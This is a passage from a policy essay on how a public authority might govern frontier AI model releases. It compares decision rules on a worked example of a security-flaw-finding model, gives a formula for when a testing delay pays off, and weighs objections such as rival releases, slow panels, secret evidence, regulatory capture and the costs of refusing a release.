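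Mushkani also lists what should trigger a pause at each stage. Before design, one trigger is a plan that reduces disputed values to a single score. After launch, another is use beyond the approved purpose. This is better than a general power to object, because a panel can point to a condition the city accepted in advance. The design is untested over a full cycle of buying, using and retiring a system, and Mushkani acknowledges that a city could complete all the paperwork without changing any decision. The cells also depend on a city council that can switch a system off, and a national panel could not switch off weights that people had already downloaded.

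### Three decision rules

Even with a good procedure, the authority needs a rule for weighing benefit against harm. It could approve the option with the largest net benefit. It could discard options that fail a safety bar and then choose the most beneficial of the rest. Or it could let groups veto options that would leave them worse off.

Suppose a developer has built a model that finds security flaws in software. Defenders can use it to repair their systems, and attackers can use it to break in. Small hospitals are in particular danger because they are slow to install repairs. The authority makes these estimates, in millions of dollars a year except for the chance of disaster:

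| | Vetted organisations only | Anyone, through the developer's servers | Downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit | 300 | 900 | 1,500 |
| Expected harm | 50 | 400 | 800 |
| Net benefit | 250 | 500 | 700 |
| Chance of a $10 billion disaster in a year | 0.2% | 0.8% | 3% |
| Net effect on small hospitals | +20 | −90 | −320 |

The expected harm already includes the disaster, and the totals include the hospitals. If the safety bar is a 1% chance of disaster in a year, each rule selects a different release:

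| Rule | Vetted organisations only | Anyone, through the developer's servers | Downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest net benefit | Acceptable, but not the best | Acceptable, but not the best | Chosen |
| Safety bar, then benefit | Passes, but not the best | Chosen | Refused |
| Veto for affected groups | Chosen | Vetoed | Vetoed |

The net-benefit rule counts everybody's gains and losses, but it relies heavily on estimates that nobody can make well. If the disaster would cost $40 billion instead of $10 billion, the net benefit of downloadable weights falls from $700 million to minus $200 million, and access through the developer's servers becomes the better option under the rule. The rule also doesn't account for who bears the harm. A loss of $320 million to small hospitals would be acceptable under it because software companies gained more.

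A safety bar still requires an estimate of the chance of disaster, but not of exactly how much harm it would do. The main value judgment is where to set the bar, since only the vetted release would pass at 0.5%, while all three would pass at 5%. That is acceptable if the legislature sets the bar before anyone knows which model it will affect. A 1% bar also treats a 0.99% risk very differently from a 1.01% risk, which is arbitrary but hard to avoid in any rule with a limit.

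The veto protects the hospitals, but restricting the model to vetted organisations gives up $250 million a year in net benefit. The developer might win the hospitals' consent by paying them $90 million a year or by repairing their software for free, and everyone else would still be $500 million better off. But money doesn't make up for a patient's death during an attack, and nobody can list every group that a general-purpose model might hurt.

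For frontier models, the best of these rules is a safety bar followed by a comparison of benefits, with a second bar that limits the loss any one group may suffer without compensation. This would give the hospitals much of the protection of a veto without letting every group block every release.

### When delay pays

Often the authority's real choice is whether to release a model now or test it for longer. A simple formula shows when waiting is worthwhile. Let *p* be the chance that the model has a serious flaw, *d* the chance that further testing finds it, *L* the loss avoided by finding it before release, and *b* the benefit the public forgoes in each month of delay. Waiting *m* months brings an expected gain of *p* × *d* × *L* and costs *m* × *b*. Waiting is therefore worthwhile if:

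*m* < *p* × *d* × *L* / *b*

Suppose a model has a 2% chance of a serious flaw that would cost $5 billion, testing would find the flaw 60% of the time, and each month of delay costs $20 million in lost benefits. The expected gain from testing is 0.02 × 0.6 × $5 billion = $60 million, so testing is worth a delay of up to 60 / 20 = 3 months.

This limit is the longest delay that breaks even, and the best delay may be shorter. The formula uses one probability of finding the flaw for the whole delay, but testers usually find the easy problems first. Suppose the 60% is made up of 30% in the first month, 20% in the second and 10% in the third. The first month is then worth $30 million, the second $20 million and the third $10 million, while each costs $20 million. The authority should stop after one or two months.

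The formula also leaves out several things that could change the answer:

- *Uncertainty about the flaw.* If the chance of a flaw is 0.2%, the limit is about nine days. If it is 10%, the limit is 15 months. Experts could easily disagree by that much.
- *Partial release.* If vetted users can have the model during the wait, the public might forgo only $5 million a month, and the limit would rise to 12 months. But those users could also do harm or leak the model.
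- *Reversibility.* A developer can correct a flaw on its own servers after release, so the loss avoided by waiting is smaller there than for downloadable weights.
- *Learning from use.* Some flaws appear only when many people use a model. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), an economic model of how companies adopt AI, finds that expected progress can make waiting more attractive, but that learning from use can outweigh the advantage.
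- *Timing.* *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models pauses in the development of increasingly dangerous AI. In its benchmark case, a month's pause is worth most at the start and does more harm than good after about month 16. By then the existing model is already dangerous, and little future danger remains for new knowledge to prevent.
- *Who gains and who loses.* The people who forgo the benefit may not be the people whom the flaw would hurt.

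An authority should therefore use the formula to check arguments rather than set release dates. A developer who calls a three-month delay absurd would have to say which number in the formula is wrong.

### "Rivals will release anyway"

If a competitor is about to release a similar model, withholding this one may forgo its benefits and prevent little harm. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this argument for downloadable weights by comparing how soon attackers and defenders could get an adequate substitute. In the baseline, withholding would slow ordinary defenders more than well-resourced attackers, because defenders take about 1.43 years on average to get a substitute and attackers take about 1.05. Those averages imply that after a year of withholding, 61% of the attackers would have a substitute but only 50% of the defenders.

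But without the release, almost no amateur attackers who lack another source would have such a capability. Releasing the model would raise the share who have it by 39 percentage points among well-resourced attackers, 50 among defenders, and nearly 100 among these amateurs. Commey therefore does not conclude that release is better. Each of the four release policies in Commey's model comes out best under some assumptions, and the substitution times are also assumed rather than measured.

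The model does show that an authority should ask a developer who uses this argument which rival will offer which ability, how soon, and to whom. The argument is strong if an equivalent AI model is already available for download, but much weaker if the rival is another company that will offer the ability only through its own monitored servers.

A release to selected defenders first is a possible compromise. It helps only if they install their protection before attackers get a substitute and before the public release. Under Commey's assumptions, if defenders deploy at an average rate of *μ* a year, attackers find substitutes at a rate of *λ* a year and the public release follows after *τ* years, the chance that a given defender is protected in time is:

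*μ* / (*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − e^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*))

If defenders take three months on average (*μ* = 4) and *λ* is 0.95, a three-month head start protects 57% of them in time, and a six-month head start protects 74%.

The argument from rivals can also be self-fulfilling, since each developer releases because it expects the others to. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) compares the AI race to a stag hunt, a game in which hunters must work together to catch a stag but can each catch a hare alone. Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 10 to each developer, racing is worth 6 whatever the other does, and slowing down alone is worth nothing. A developer should then slow down if it thinks the other is more than 60% likely to do the same, so better information about rivals could be enough to end the race.

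Landemore and Tang argue that evaluators can't give a rival that assurance when the labs engage them and define the thresholds. They propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity and is independent of labs and governments. An authority with published criteria would provide some assurance at home, but a foreign government might trust it no more than it trusts the labs. If a developer values a lead above a shared slowdown, the game is not a stag hunt, and information alone won't stop that developer. The authority could still apply the same gates to foreign models in its own market, though it could not keep out weights published abroad.

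### "Panels are too slow"

A panel that started from nothing for each model would never keep up with the pace of frontier releases.

A standing panel would avoid most of this delay because its members would already know the subject and would have set the general criteria in advance. If a developer released 12 models in a year and only two raised a new question, the panel would hear two cases. Evaluators would also have started work at the internal-use gate, so much of the evidence would exist before the developer asked to release the model. If the authority missed its own deadline, the developer could offer the model to vetted organisations but not to the public. Both sides would have a reason to finish because both would lose something under this arrangement.

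Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest publishing how long each model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. A growing gap would be a warning sign that developers were starting new models before anyone had resolved the problems found in the last one. It would not prove that a model was unsafe, since the length of a review doesn't determine its quality. But if the objection to independent review is that nobody can check models as fast as companies build them, the companies may be going too fast.

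### "The evidence is secret or dangerous"

Evaluators can't publish instructions for making a weapon, and developers have legitimate trade secrets. A panel that sees neither might seem unable to judge.

Most of the panel's questions don't depend on details such as which flaws the model found. To decide whether small hospitals should bear more risk, for example, its members need to know how much easier attacks would become and how sure the evaluators are. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that an outside supervisor read the full record, that the public get a summary, and that the record's existence never be kept secret.

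The panel would still have to trust the evaluators. An authority could reduce this problem by having a second team check the secret evidence and by publishing any disagreement between the teams. If the authority announces a refusal on security grounds, thieves will learn that the weights are worth stealing, so it should first be satisfied with the developer's security.

### "Companies will capture the process"

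Developers would have more money, staff and technical knowledge than the authority, and the authority's experts might hope to work for them later. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to the 737 MAX. The American regulator let Boeing check much of its own aircraft, and two crashes killed 346 people.

They recommend that every developer pay into a common fund for its supervisors, so that no company pays the people who examine it, and that supervisors wait before taking a job with a developer. Three of the four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have an interest in more such reviews, but both safeguards are ordinary in banking. Choosing the lay panel by lottery also helps, because a company can't know years ahead whom to befriend. The company could still influence the briefing material, so the panel needs someone paid to argue against the company's case.

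Formal independence doesn't ensure that a supervisor will use its powers. Switzerland's financial regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and had worried about the bank for years, but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want supervisors to show that they have used or tested their power to stop a system, and they want a count of how many decisions changed after a challenge. If developers changed nothing after 50 challenges, something would probably be wrong, though a developer that prepared thoroughly would also have less to change.

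### "Refusal has victims too"

If the authority refuses a model that would have helped doctors find cancers earlier, some people will die who could have lived, and nobody will know who they were. The victims of a bad release may appear on the news, so an official who wants to avoid blame will refuse too often. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention a similar danger in medicine, where a surgeon can keep their death rate low by turning away the sickest patients.

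This is a good reason to make the authority weigh the benefits lost by refusing. Each refusal should state what those benefits are, who would have received them, and what they can use instead. Reviewers should judge officials by the evidence available at the time, so that officials don't lose their careers over careful approvals that turn out badly while careless refusals go unnoticed. Before refusing a release, the authority should also check whether it could approve a more limited one. In the invented case, refusing downloadable weights would still allow a release worth $500 million a year.

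The objection does not show that developers should decide instead. A company also overlooks some victims, because it loses sales when it withholds a model but rarely pays for all the damage when a released model hurts strangers. People harmed by a refusal can at least appeal to a public authority, which has to answer them and can reopen the decision.
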